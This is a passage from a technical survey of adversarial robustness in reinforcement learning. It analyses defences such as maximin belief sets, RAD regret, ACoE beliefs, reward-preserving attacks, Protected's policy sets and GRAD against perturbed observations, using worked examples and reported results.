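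Swapping the values and action rules on five of the seeds suggests that the pessimistic target adds nothing on this grid. Under the search attack, the maximin rule scored 1.86 with PB-GT's values and 0.82 with the pessimistic values, while the greedy rule scored below −15 with both. Five seeds are few, but the gap between the rules is large and appeared on every seed.

The small loss without an attack may depend on the chosen budget. Venkatesh and colleagues picked 0.25 after preliminary runs with a different training schedule. In one set of those runs, the maximin agent's average return without an attack was negative at every budget from 0.25 to 0.5.

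In their third environment, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, and readings can be off by up to 0.05 in each of four coordinates. An ordinary agent scores 500 without interference, 291 under random noise and 300 under a search attack. Venkatesh and colleagues kept this agent's learned values and changed only the test rule, to maximin over the box, and it scored 500 in all three cases. Agents that had also trained pessimistically scored 500, 484 and 459 respectively, so the extra training brought no benefit here. This is the clearest evidence that the test rule can provide robustness by itself.

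The protection depends heavily on the budget. In a further test on two seeds, the attacker chose the worst of nine combinations of angle and speed errors for the pole and added it at every step. The maximin agent scored 500 at a budget of 0.05, 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15. The agent on the line of cells also learned nothing from a constant error. In another test, the attacker could falsify only the position and angle readings. Accurate speed readings helped the agent connect one position to the next, and the box shrank to about a tenth of its original width in position and angle.

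The maximin rule took 6.8 times as long per decision as the greedy rule on the small grid, 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long on CartPole. The absolute times are still short, at 1.14 milliseconds per decision on CartPole. But the CartPole agent checks only 16 points, using two values for each of four coordinates. The same scheme would need 2,048 points for the Hopper robot's 11 coordinates and more than $10^{33}$ for Ant's 111. Larger problems therefore need bounds like CARRL's or learned approximations like BP-DQN's.

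### How much memory could help

A belief set is only one way to use past observations, and the maximin rule does not make the best possible use of them. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) computes how well an agent can do when it and the attacker both make the best use of everything they have observed. The algorithm tightens upper and lower bounds on the game's value until they nearly meet. The resulting strategies are optimal to within a chosen tolerance, but only for a given starting distribution, because even with memory there may be no policy that is best from every start.

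They tried the algorithm on the first 12 decisions of Freeway, holding each action for 30 frames. From the usual start, the best plan was a fixed sequence of moves that needs no observations, so no attack could affect it. To create uncertainty, they started the game on one of two nearly identical screens and let the attacker make the agent confuse the two. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker and 0.759 with one when neither side had memory. Giving both sides memory raised it to 0.817, recovering about three fifths of the loss.

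Memory can also help the attacker. In a two-step game designed by Kaplowitz and colleagues, the agent's value falls from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gain memory, because the attacker can then adapt its false reports to the agent's first action. Memory never lowers the best value the agent can guarantee against a given class of attackers, but evaluations that give memory only to the agent can overstate the benefit of memory.

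Solving such games exactly is feasible only over short horizons. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30, and a ten-step game with four actions took about 37 minutes.

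## Minimising regret and counterfactual error

The maximin rule judges an action only by its worst outcome, even if the action would do very well when the observation is true. Another approach trains the agent to earn reward while limiting how much it would lose if its observation were false. Belaire and colleagues first did this with regret-based adversarial defence (RAD), which assumes the worst nearby state. Their later method, based on adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE), averages over the nearby states using a belief about which one is the true state.

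### RAD's version of regret

For an observation $z$, a policy $\pi$ and an attacker $\nu$, RAD defines regret as

$$\delta^{\pi,\nu}(z) = V^\pi(z) - V^{\pi,\nu}(z).$$

The first term is the policy's value if $z$ is the true state and nobody attacks. The second is its value if the attacker produced $z$ from some other state and keeps attacking.

Savage's regret compares an action with the best one available, whereas RAD's compares a policy's value in the observed state with its value in the true state. In the earlier driving example, suppose the wall appears to be two metres away ($s_1$) but is really one metre away ($s_2$). Moving right by a metre is worth 10 in $s_1$ and −20 in $s_2$, so its RAD regret is 30. Moving half a metre has a RAD regret of 7, and holding course has a RAD regret of 0. Holding course is therefore best by RAD's measure, as it is under maximin, while moving half a metre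 is best by Savage's. An action worth −5 in both states would also have a RAD regret of 0, so a low regret means only that an attack reduces the agent's reward very little, and the agent may still do badly.

### Why regret cannot be minimised step by step

The ideal RAD policy minimises the largest regret an attacker can cause, measured from the first observation. A small example shows why Q-learning may not find it.

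Suppose the car's first action takes it to road X if the reading is true and to road Y if it is false. On Y, the attacker keeps the car's value at 4 whatever the car does. On X, steady driving is worth 10 with or without an attack, while timid driving is worth 5 without an attack and 3 with one. There is no discounting, and the car earns no reward on the way to either road.

From X onwards, steady driving has a regret of 0 and timid driving a regret of 2. Over the whole drive, however, timid driving has the lower regret. A steady driver expects 10 without an attack, but the attacker can hold it to 4 by sending it to Y, a regret of 6. A timid driver expects 5 without an attack and gets 3 at worst, a regret of 2. The policy that minimises regret over the whole drive therefore does not minimise it over the second part.

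The trouble is that regret subtracts the value of an attacked run from that of an unattacked run, and the two runs soon reach different states. RAD's surrogate, cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER), avoids this by following a single run:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{CCER}}(z,a) = R(z,a) - \min_{s \in B(z)} R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z'}\Big[\min_{a'} \delta_{\mathrm{CCER}}(z',a')\Big].$$

At each step, CCER adds the gap between the reward at the observed state $z$ and the lowest reward the same action could earn at a nearby state. The next state $z'$ follows from $z$ as if $z$ were the true state. Because the total from the next step onwards no longer depends on what an attacker did earlier, an agent can minimise CCER by working backwards.

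But CCER compares immediate rewards, whereas regret compares values. If a false reading leads to a mistake that leaves the immediate reward unchanged but greatly reduces later rewards, the gap at the present step is zero. This matters most when rewards are rare. In Pong, where most steps earn nothing, the Q-learning version of RAD scored 14 out of a possible 21 under both attacks tested. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that its training data are poor when rewards are sparse or mostly alike.

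### Three ways to train with CCER

RAD-DRN works like a DQN, but its network predicts cumulative regret and the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted value. Minimising regret alone does not encourage the agent to earn reward, since an agent that collects nothing anywhere has no regret. Belaire and colleagues therefore also train an ordinary DQN, then train a final network for 500 episodes to maximise $V^\pi(z) - \beta\, \delta_{\mathrm{CCER}}^\pi(z)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the agent is. At each step, this network can choose only between the DQN's preferred action and the lowest-regret action.

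RAD-PPO uses a policy gradient in which an action has a positive advantage if its predicted regret is lower than the policy's average regret at that observation. The published gradient has no term for return, but the trained robots still learn to run, so the implementation probably also keeps PPO's ordinary objective.

Neither version trains on attacked observations, because agents that do can perform poorly under unfamiliar disturbances. Belaire and colleagues tested a Hopper agent trained with PA-ATLA under random changes of up to 0.15, which are much milder than the attacks it had trained on. Its return fell from 3,449 to 1,564, while RAD-PPO's fell only from 3,473 to 3,415.

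The remaining version, RAD-CHT, does train against attackers. It borrows from cognitive hierarchy theory, a model of players who each assume that their opponents think less far ahead. At level 0, both the agent and the attacker act at random. At each higher level $k$, the attacker learns to harm the lower-level agents, and the agent learns to minimise regret against a mixture of the lower-level attackers. The attacker at level $i$ has a weight proportional to $(k-1)^i/i!$, which is a Poisson distribution cut off at level $k-1$. For example, a level-3 agent gives weights of 20%, 40% and 40% to the attackers at levels 0, 1 and 2.

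Each attacker in the mixture implies a different true state behind the observation. RAD-CHT replaces the minimum in CCER with the weighted average of the rewards in those states, so the weights resemble a belief over the true state. But they depend only on the attackers' levels, so they stay the same even when an observation fits one attacker much better than another.

Belaire and colleagues compared the three versions in driving simulators. Each cell in the table gives the score without an attack, then under a learned attacker that shifts the reported position of a nearby vehicle, then under PGD. The attackers could act only on every second step.

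| Agent | Highway | Merging | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 24.9 / 3.7 / 15.7 | 14.8 / 7.0 / 10.8 | 9.6 / 9.0 / 9.0 | 9.9 / 1.3 / 8.6 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 / 22.7 / 18.8 | 14.9 / 13.2 / 11.8 | 10.4 / 9.3 / 9.2 | 10.0 / 10.0 / 9.7 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 / 20.6 / 20.0 | 13.9 / 13.9 / 11.7 | 9.2 / 9.0 / 9.1 | 9.9 / 9.7 / 9.6 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 / 21.1 / 21.5 | 14.7 / 14.7 / 13.0 | 9.8 / 9.1 / 9.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 / 4.7 |

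RAD-CHT is the most robust version in the highway and merging tasks. At the intersection, it scores about 4.5 with or without an attack, while every other agent scores at least 8 without one. We would expect this from an objective that measures only how much an attack lowers the score, because an agent can do well on it by driving equally badly in both cases.

### ACoE: averaging over the possible true states

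RAD's minimum assumes that the true state is always the worst one nearby. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this assumption with a belief $b$ over the nearby states. Their measure, ACoE, is

$$V(s_o) - U(b),$$

where $s_o$ is the observation. $V(s_o)$ is the policy's value if the observation is true and nobody attacks, and $U(b)$ is the same policy's value when the true state follows the belief and the attacker keeps altering observations.

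In the driving example, suppose the reading says $s_1$ and the belief gives $s_2$ a probability of $p$. The error is $30p$ for moving a metre, $7p$ for moving half a metre and 0 for holding course. As with regret, minimising the error alone would always select holding course, so the training objective has to include the ordinary value too. Subtracting the error with a weight $\lambda$ gives

$$V(s_o) - \lambda\,[V(s_o) - U(b)] = (1-\lambda)\,V(s_o) + \lambda\, U(b).$$

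This is a weighted average of trusting the observation and trusting the belief. For a single decision with fixed values, it means maximising expected value with the probability of $s_2$ reduced from $p$ to $\lambda p$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, as in the experiments, a car that assigns $s_2$ a 50% probability acts as if the probability were 10%, and moves a full metre. If the belief were a correct posterior probability, $\lambda = 1$ would give the highest expected value. A much smaller $\lambda$ makes sense only if the belief is too pessimistic or attacks are rare.

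### The cumulative version and its error bound

ACoE has the same problem as regret, because its two values follow different runs. Writing out one step of each, with $R(b,a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ under the belief, gives

$$V(s_o) - U(b) = R(s_o,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s'_o)] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[U(b')].$$

Here $T$ is the distribution of the next state if the observation is true, and $P$ is the distribution of the next observation given the belief and the attacker. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_P[V(s'_o)]$ splits the future part in two. One piece, $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_P[V(s'_o) - U(b')]$, is the same error one step later. The other, $\gamma(\mathbb{E}_T[V] - \mathbb{E}_P[V])$, comes from the difference between the two distributions. Dropping that second piece at every step leaves the cumulative error, C-ACoE:

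$$\delta(s_o,b) = R(s_o,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s'_o,b')\big].$$

Theorem 3.2 in the paper bounds what this leaves out. If the total-variation distance between $T$ and $P$ is never more than $\Xi$, and $K$ is the largest value of any state, then C-ACoE differs from ACoE by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K \Xi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $K$ can be 100. A distance of 0.1 gives a bound of $0.99 \times 100 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 990$. But returns lie between 0 and 100, so ACoE always lies between −100 and 100. Keeping the bound below 10 would require a distance of about 0.001. In a simulator where each action has one definite result, the distance is 1 whenever the false observation and the true state lead to different next states, however close those next states are.

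Belaire and colleagues therefore prove a second bound using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It has two conditions. The policy's value must change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and taking the same action from two states within $\epsilon$ of each other must lead to next-state distributions at most $\xi$ apart. The bound is then

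$$\frac{\gamma L(\xi + \epsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\xi$ accounts for the current error's effect on the next state, and $\epsilon$ accounts for the attacker's next alteration. If actions neither spread nearby states apart nor bring them together, $\xi$ equals $\epsilon$ and the bound is $198\,\epsilon L$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 20 when $L$ is 1 and 198 when $L$ is 10, so it is useful only where value changes gently with position. A cliff edge violates the first condition, and so can a policy that switches abruptly between good and bad actions.

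### What the cumulative error misses

The dropped part can contain most of the harm, and the agent can often reduce it, although Belaire and colleagues describe this part as a structural difference that the agent cannot control.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step near a cliff. Its reading puts it two steps from the edge, but there is an even chance that it is only one step away. It steps towards the edge and earns 1. If the reading was correct, it keeps earning, for a total value of 100; otherwise it falls and earns nothing more. Its value under the belief is $1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 50.5$, so its ACoE is $100 - 50.5 = 49.5$.

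If the later readings are accurate, C-ACoE is zero. The immediate reward was the same in both states, and the agent correctly observes that it has fallen, so no later gap appears either. The dropped part therefore contains the entire loss of 49.5. The agent could have avoided this loss by staying further from the edge, but C-ACoE gives it no reason to do so.

A large penalty on the step that causes the fall would fix part of the problem, because it would appear in the reward gap. The driving simulators penalise collisions this way, but in Hopper and Walker2d a fall mainly loses future reward, because it ends the run.

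### Training with δ-PPO

Computing exact beliefs requires the transition probabilities, so Belaire and colleagues make the belief depend only on the current observation. The cumulative error then also depends only on the observation, and they argue that it obeys a Bellman equation with observations in place of states. The equation is exact only if the current observation and action determine the probabilities of the next observation. Under attack, those probabilities also depend on the hidden true state, and therefore on earlier events, so the equation is an approximation.

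The resulting algorithm, δ-PPO, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of experience.
2. For each step $t$, add up the discounted rewards that followed it, and separately the discounted gaps $R(s_o,a) - R(b,a)$. The second sum is the error-to-go, $\hat{\delta}_t$.
3. Estimate the ordinary advantage $\hat{A}_t$ with the value network, as in standard PPO.
4. Replace it with $\hat{A}_t - \lambda \hat{\delta}_t$.
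5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, then train the value network on the reward sums and a second network on the error sums.

Suppose an action did better than average, with an advantage of 3. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and an error-to-go of 10, its adjusted advantage is 1, and PPO makes the action somewhat more likely. With an error-to-go of 20, the adjusted advantage is −1 and PPO makes it less likely.

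The adjustment uses the whole error-to-go, without subtracting the average error at that observation as an advantage would. If every available action has an error of about 20, all of them lose 4 points, even though choosing between them doesn't affect the error. In ordinary policy-gradient training, a penalty shared by every action leaves the average update unchanged but makes the updates noisier. Belaire and colleagues tried subtracting the average and found no improvement.

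A DQN version learns the error as a second set of action values and takes the action with the highest $Q(s_o,a) - \lambda\,\delta(s_o,a)$.

### Rewards in states the agent has not visited

Both RAD and ACoE need the reward that an action would have earned in nearby states, but the agent observes a reward only for the state it was in. According to RAD's appendix, a separate network, built like a DQN, estimates the lowest reward among nearby states. RAD samples ten neighbours to represent the perturbation set, after trials with 2, 5, 10 and 20.

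The ACoE paper also samples ten neighbours and uses their rewards in its formulas, but it does not say where these rewards come from. It says only that the network for the cumulative error resembles RAD's. A simulator could supply exact rewards by restarting from each neighbour, but this would add ten simulated steps for every real one. A learned estimate needs less computation, but it can miss sudden drops in reward that the agent has never experienced, which are the most important ones for the penalty to include.

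### Two beliefs based on the policy's sensitivity

An attack does harm by changing the agent's action. Adversary-aware belief estimation (A2B) therefore gives more weight to nearby states where the policy would have acted very differently:

$$b(s) = \frac{e^{D_{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_o))}}{\sum_{s'} e^{D_{KL}(\pi(s')\,\|\,\pi(s_o))}},$$

where the sum runs over the sampled neighbours. If three candidates have KL divergences of 0, 0.5 and 2, their weights are 10%, 16% and 74%.

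Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation (A3B) also asks whether an attacker in state $s$ would have had a better option than showing $s_o$. It computes the strongest attack $\nu(s)$ it can find from each candidate, and scores the candidate by a ratio. With $D(x,s)$ for the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities at $x$ and at $s$, the score and the weight are

$$z(s) = \frac{D(s_o,s)}{D(\nu(s),s)}, \qquad b(s) \propto e^{z(s)}.$$

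Suppose there are two candidates for the true state, and showing $s_o$ in either one changes the policy's behaviour by 0.4. The strongest attack would change it by 0.5 in the first state and by 2 in the second, so the scores are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.4/2 = 0.2. An attacker in the second state would probably have shown something else, so the second state gets a weight of 35% and the first gets 65%.

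These weights add up to 1, but they are not Bayesian posteriors. A Bayesian agent would multiply each state's prior probability by the likelihood of the observation in that state. A3B's ratio is a rough substitute for the likelihood. Neither method uses the prior, so the same observation leads to the same belief whether the wall is close 5% of the time on that road or half the time.

The weights also depend on the agent's own policy. Suppose the car moves a metre with probability 0.9 and otherwise holds course when it reads $s_1$, and that these probabilities are swapped when it reads $s_2$. After a reading of $s_1$, with only these two candidates, A2B gives $s_2$ a weight of 85% and A3B gives it 73%. If training makes the car behave identically in both states, A2B's weight on $s_2$ drops to 50% and A3B's score becomes undefined (0/0), although the road and the attacker have not changed.

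Both methods give the lowest possible score to the case where the observation is true, because the policy then behaves no differently. They assume that an attack has probably happened, and the small $\lambda$ may work partly by offsetting this assumption.

The two methods differ in how sharply they separate the candidates. A2B's scores have no upper limit. For a robot whose actions have Gaussian noise, halving the noise's standard deviation quadruples every divergence. A candidate that had a divergence of 1 before the halving then outweighs the observed state by 55 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, even though the policy's average actions are the same.

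A3B weights the candidates much more evenly. An attacker in state $s$ could have chosen the observation $s_o$, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1 if $\nu(s)$ is the strongest attack. One candidate's weight can then be at most $e$ (about 2.7) times another's. With ten candidates, the largest possible weight is 23% and the smallest is 4%, compared with 10% each for a plain average. Larger differences can arise only when the search for $\nu(s)$ fails to find the strongest attack.

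### Changing the settings

Belaire and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ on HalfCheetah. An undefended PPO agent scores 5,794 there without an attack and 1,491 under MAD.

| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural return | 5,620 | 5,578 | 5,538 | 5,557 | 4,994 | 4,286 |
| Return under MAD | 4,897 | 4,971 | 4,986 | 5,002 | 4,731 | 4,021 |

Small changes in $\lambda$ around 0.2 make almost no difference. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the share of return lost to the attack from 10% to 6%, but the agent does worse both with and without the attack. At 0.1, the agent is nearly as robust as at 0.2. Almost all the improvement over PPO therefore comes between 0 and 0.1, a range the study did not test.

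The number of sampled neighbours mattered even less. With two neighbours, the agent scored 5,521 without an attack and 4,981 under MAD, compared with 5,528 and 4,986 with ten. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to the exponential weighting, which they say favours extreme scores. That explanation could apply to A2B, but A3B's weights can hardly favour any neighbour when its scores stay between 0 and 1. A simpler explanation is that the belief is close to a plain average, whose expected value is the same for any sample size.

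Giving A3B a two-step history also changed little. On HalfCheetah, its return under MAD rose from 4,986 to 5,002, and on Hopper from 3,370 to 3,411. In highway driving, its score without an attack rose from 25.8 to 28.8. The history version scores every pair of a possible previous state and a possible current state, so ten candidates at each step give a hundred pairs. But its formula does not account for whether the agent's last action could have led from one state to the other. It therefore cannot rule out impossible states, which is what gives Sun and Zheng's belief sets their advantage. We can infer little from the small gain about the value of memory that does use the dynamics.

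A3B also coped with attacks larger than its training budget of 0.1. On HalfCheetah, its return under MAD was 4,986 at a budget of 0.15 and 4,907 at 0.2, but fell to 3,896 at 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1,477. On Hopper, the return fell from 3,512 at 0.15 to 3,023 at 0.3.

In the same test, A3B lost less than Protected-PPO, a defence that trains several policies and learns during deployment which one to use. But the comparison on HalfCheetah is doubtful because, at a budget of 0.15, Protected-PPO scores 4,551 in this test and 5,296 under the same attack elsewhere in the paper.

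### What produces the robustness

The 2025 conference version, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that earlier defences fall short because they do not directly account for the agent's uncertainty about its true state. ACoE's good scores are consistent with this hypothesis, but also with a simpler one, that any penalty on reward differences between nearby states would work as well, whether or not its weights resemble a belief.

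The choice of weights seems to have some effect. On Walker2d, A3B's return under MAD was 5,025 and A2B's was 4,636. Belaire and colleagues report that weights based on KL divergence worked better than ones based on distance or on the lowest reward, though they give no figures. But different weights also change the penalty's size and noise. A2B can put nearly all its weight on one randomly sampled neighbour, so A3B may do better only because it averages over more of them.

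The same doubt applies to the comparison with RAD. Without an attack, RAD scored 4,426 on HalfCheetah and A3B scored 5,538. RAD subtracts the lowest reward nearby and A3B subtracts an average, so A3B's penalty is milder at the same $\lambda$. That difference alone could explain A3B's higher score.

In smooth environments, A3B's penalty may be very mild. Suppose the reward rises by 0.2 when the state moves slightly in one direction and falls by 0.2 when it moves equally far the other way. A smooth policy changes its behaviour about equally in either direction, so A2B and A3B give the two neighbours similar weights. The average gap is then close to zero, whereas RAD's gap is 0.2. The ACoE penalty becomes large mainly where the reward falls steeply on one side without rising on the other, such as beside a wall or another car.

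Penalising that makes sense in a driving simulator. HalfCheetah's reward depends mostly on forward speed and has few such drops, yet ACoE more than triples the return under attack there. Neither a good belief nor a large reward penalty obviously explains this. Some of the robustness might come from the training setup, since Belaire and colleagues built their agents by modifying WocaR's published code. Training with $\lambda = 0$ in that code would show how much the penalty contributes.

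The most informative test of the belief would use an agent that weights every sampled neighbour equally, with $\lambda$ tuned separately. If this agent matched A3B, the belief would be adding nothing. A small grid world with a known attacker would allow a stronger test, because the true Bayesian posterior could replace the scores. If earlier defences fell short because they did not account for uncertainty about the true state, an agent with the correct posterior should clearly outperform both A3B and the equal-weight agent.

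## Objectives between the average and the worst case

ACoE is less pessimistic than a worst-case objective because it averages over the possible true states. Another way to reduce pessimism is to limit the attacker during training, so that the agent still faces deliberate attacks but not the strongest one at every step.

### Attacks that leave some return within reach

Some agents cannot learn unless the attacker limits the strength of its attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. If there is another route, strong attacks near the bridge teach the agent to avoid it. But if the bridge is the only route to the goal, an attack that hides the agent's position there makes crossing impossible, and the agent never earns the reward it needs to learn from.

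Schott and colleagues therefore limit how much return an attack may destroy. Let $Q^*$ be the optimal value without an attack, $Q^*_{\mathrm{worst}}$ the best value any policy can reach under the strongest attack in the budget, and $Q^*_\nu$ the best value a policy adapted to attack $\nu$ can reach. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

$$Q^*_\nu(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\, Q^*_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\, Q^*(s,a).$$

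Suppose an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, an attack is allowed only if the agent can still achieve a value of at least $0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 100 = 68$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 allows every attack within the budget, which is ordinary worst-case training, while setting it to 1 allows only attacks that don't reduce the value a well-adapted agent can achieve, such as noise it can learn to filter out.

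Because the limit is a weighted average, $\alpha$ roughly sets how much natural return the agent will give up for safety, much like the weight on the worst-case value in WocaR. In the two-route WocaR example, the agent prefers the safer route when $\alpha$ is below about 0.4. This threshold is approximate because the agent may still be able to get more than the minimum under attack.

If the perturbation budget is so large that the strongest attack reduces every action to the same value, the worst-case term no longer favors one route over another. Schott and colleagues prove that the ordinary optimal policy then remains optimal for any $\alpha$ above zero. Training with such a budget can teach an agent to cope with noise, but does not encourage it to take a safer route.

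### Choosing the size of each perturbation

Computing these values exactly is infeasible for large problems, so the deep-learning version estimates them with two critic networks. The first predicts the return under attacks of constant size, and its predictions for size zero and for the full budget replace the natural and worst-case values in the formula. The second predicts the return if the attacker uses a perturbation of a given size now and stays within the limit afterwards. A standard gradient attack chooses the perturbation's direction.

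At each step the algorithm checks 40 sizes, starting from the full budget and shrinking by a quarter each time, and finds the largest one whose predicted return is at least the limit. Suppose the limit is 68 and the critic predicts returns of 30 for a size of 0.3, 52 for 0.225 and 70 for 0.169, so the largest permitted size is 0.169. On a narrow bridge, where a small error greatly reduces the return, the permitted size would be much smaller.

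The attacker draws its attack size from an exponential distribution so that the critic learns about the whole range of permitted sizes. The distribution puts 99% of draws below the permitted maximum, and the average draw is only about 22% of it. The critics also estimate the return of a slowly updated copy of the current agent, not that of the best adapted policy. An $\alpha$ of 0.6 in the experiments therefore corresponds only loosely to 0.6 in the definition, and the training attacks are much milder than that value suggests.

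Schott and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million more with different values of $\alpha$. Agents with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 kept strong returns across all the attack sizes tested, and 0.6 did best. Agents trained against one fixed size did well mainly against that size. Training on sizes drawn uniformly at random gave broader protection, but the agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ still earned more, both without an attack and at every size of the main attack.

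The comparison with random sizes is the most useful, because both methods vary the size but only one adapts it to the state. The evidence is still thin, because the study tests one robot, with three training runs per setting and no learned attacker. The attacks may also be weak. The study limits the overall length of the perturbation to at most 0.2, whereas changing each of HalfCheetah's 17 coordinates by 0.15, as most studies of this robot allow, gives a length of 0.62. However, studies may scale the observations differently.

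### Several policies instead of one

Each value of $\alpha$ commits the agent to one compromise. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small set of policies and chooses among them based on returns after deployment. Its method, Protected, keeps only non-dominated policies. The made-up returns below illustrate what "non-dominated" means.

| Policy | No attack | Attack in every episode | Attack in half the episodes |
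|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Cautious | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Balanced | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Weak | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A set of policies dominates another policy if some member, or some random mixture of members, does at least as well against every attacker. Choosing between Bold and Cautious by coin toss earns 7 and 5 in the first two columns, so together they dominate Weak, although neither alone beats it in both columns. No mixture of Bold and Cautious matches Balanced in both columns, so Balanced is non-dominated. It is the best choice when attacks occur in one third to two thirds of episodes.

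Training starts with one policy and repeatedly adds the one that can beat the existing set by the largest margin against some attacker. In this example, it would start with Bold. Cautious then adds 6 points under constant attack, and Balanced adds 1 point when half the episodes are attacked. Weak adds nothing, so the search stops. In practice, PPO trains each new policy alongside a PA-AD attacker that is trained to widen the new policy's lead over the old ones. This attacker searches for situations that the existing set handles badly, which are not necessarily the ones with the lowest return.

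The set may have to be large. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with $H$ steps in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls at least a quarter of a point short of the best policy against some attacker. The total return in this problem can reach $H$ points, so a quarter of a point is small by comparison when $H$ is large. On the MuJoCo robots, three policies worked well, and sets of five and seven did better.

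### Learning which policy to use

After deployment, Protected draws one policy at the start of each episode and adjusts the weights when the episode ends. It uses EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices in which the agent learns the payoff only of the option it took. The weight of policy $\pi$ after $t$ episodes is

$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \hat{R}_i(\pi)\Big), \qquad \hat{R}_i(\pi) = \begin{cases} R_i / \omega_i(\pi) & \text{if episode } i \text{ used } \pi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

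where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and $\beta$ is a learning rate. The division makes up for how rarely the agent tries a policy. If a policy has a weight of 0.2, the agent uses it in about one episode in five, so a return of 8 counts as 40 and the average comes out right.

Regret has another meaning here. It is the total return of the best single policy in hindsight minus the total return the agent earned. With $K$ policies and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, and at most 1 point of reward per step, the expected regret per episode is at most

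$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the most by which a policy outside the set could beat the best one inside it against any attacker. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is $0.20H$, a fifth of the highest possible return. For the first 32 episodes it exceeds $H$ and guarantees nothing, and bringing it down to $0.05H$ takes about 12,900 episodes. The robots did better than this worst-case figure, and in the tests against unknown attackers the best policy emerged within 800 episodes.

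No algorithm can efficiently offer such a guarantee against all possible policies. In Liu and colleagues' proof, the attacker shows the same observation in every state, and the agent earns a reward only if it takes the right action at all $H$ steps. The agent can then only try action sequences one by one, and with two actions and 20 steps there are over a million sequences. Liu and colleagues note that small perturbations in smooth environments may avoid this problem.

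Performance depends on the quality of the set as well as on the adaptation. When EXP3 chose among already trained ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR agents, it scored 3,158 on Walker2d under PA-AD, compared with 5,803 when it chose from Protected's own set. On HalfCheetah, the two sets scored almost the same. Training Protected's set takes about twice as long as training PA-ATLA or WocaR.

### Learning from a crash

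Belaire and colleagues object that Protected changes its weights only after an episode ends, although the agent receives new observations at every step. They argue that a self-driving car cannot adapt to an attacker after a catastrophe, let alone over 800 complete runs.

This objection is decisive when even one bad episode is unacceptable. EXP3 starts with equal weights, so an agent with the Bold, Cautious and Balanced policies would use Bold in about a third of its first episodes, and would earn only 2 in each of those episodes if attacked. The designer could leave Bold out, which would raise the lowest return in the table from 2 to 4 but cut the highest natural return from 10 to 8.

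The objection is weak when failures do little harm and the task is short. A sorting arm that can retry a failed grasp might complete 800 episodes in a few hours. But the arm also needs a reliable measure of its return. A simulator calculates reward from the true state, whereas a robot that calculates it from altered readings could give a bad policy a high score. A separate count of correctly sorted parcels would avoid this.

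### Attacks that change gradually

The usual attacker can report the car a metre too far left at one step and a metre too far right at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that real disturbances seldom behave like this. Wind that blows from one direction now will probably blow from a similar direction a moment later. With $p_t$ for the difference between the observation and the true state, they require

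$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\epsilon}.$$

They usually set $\bar{\epsilon}$ to $\epsilon/5$, so an error takes ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. Once $\bar{\epsilon}$ reaches $2\epsilon$, the second condition no longer restricts anything.

The strongest gradual attack cannot do more damage than the strongest unrestricted one, because an unrestricted attacker could also choose the gradual attack. But when Liang and colleagues attacked agents trained with WocaR, tightening the limit $\bar{\epsilon}$ to 0.02 made the learned attacks more damaging. The unrestricted attackers had evidently failed to find a stronger attack that was available to them. A tighter limit leaves fewer attacks to search through, and a steady push in one direction can topple a robot that would withstand pushes from alternating sides. A steady error is also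 the hardest kind for a belief set to detect.

Their defence, GRAD, treats training as a game and solves it approximately with an existing method called policy space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Play every agent policy trained so far against every attacker trained so far, and record the average returns in a table.
2. Find the equilibrium of this table, which is a random mixture of policies for the agent and a random mixture of attackers for the other side.
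3. Train a new policy against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of policies.
4. Add both to the table and repeat until neither side gains much from a new entry.

This breaks the cycle that ATLA can fall into in the ring of three states. There, each of the two policies earns 100 against one of the two attackers and 0 against the other. The equilibrium is to play each policy half the time, which earns an average of 50 against either attacker. The next round then searches for replies to that mixture instead of to the latest opponent.

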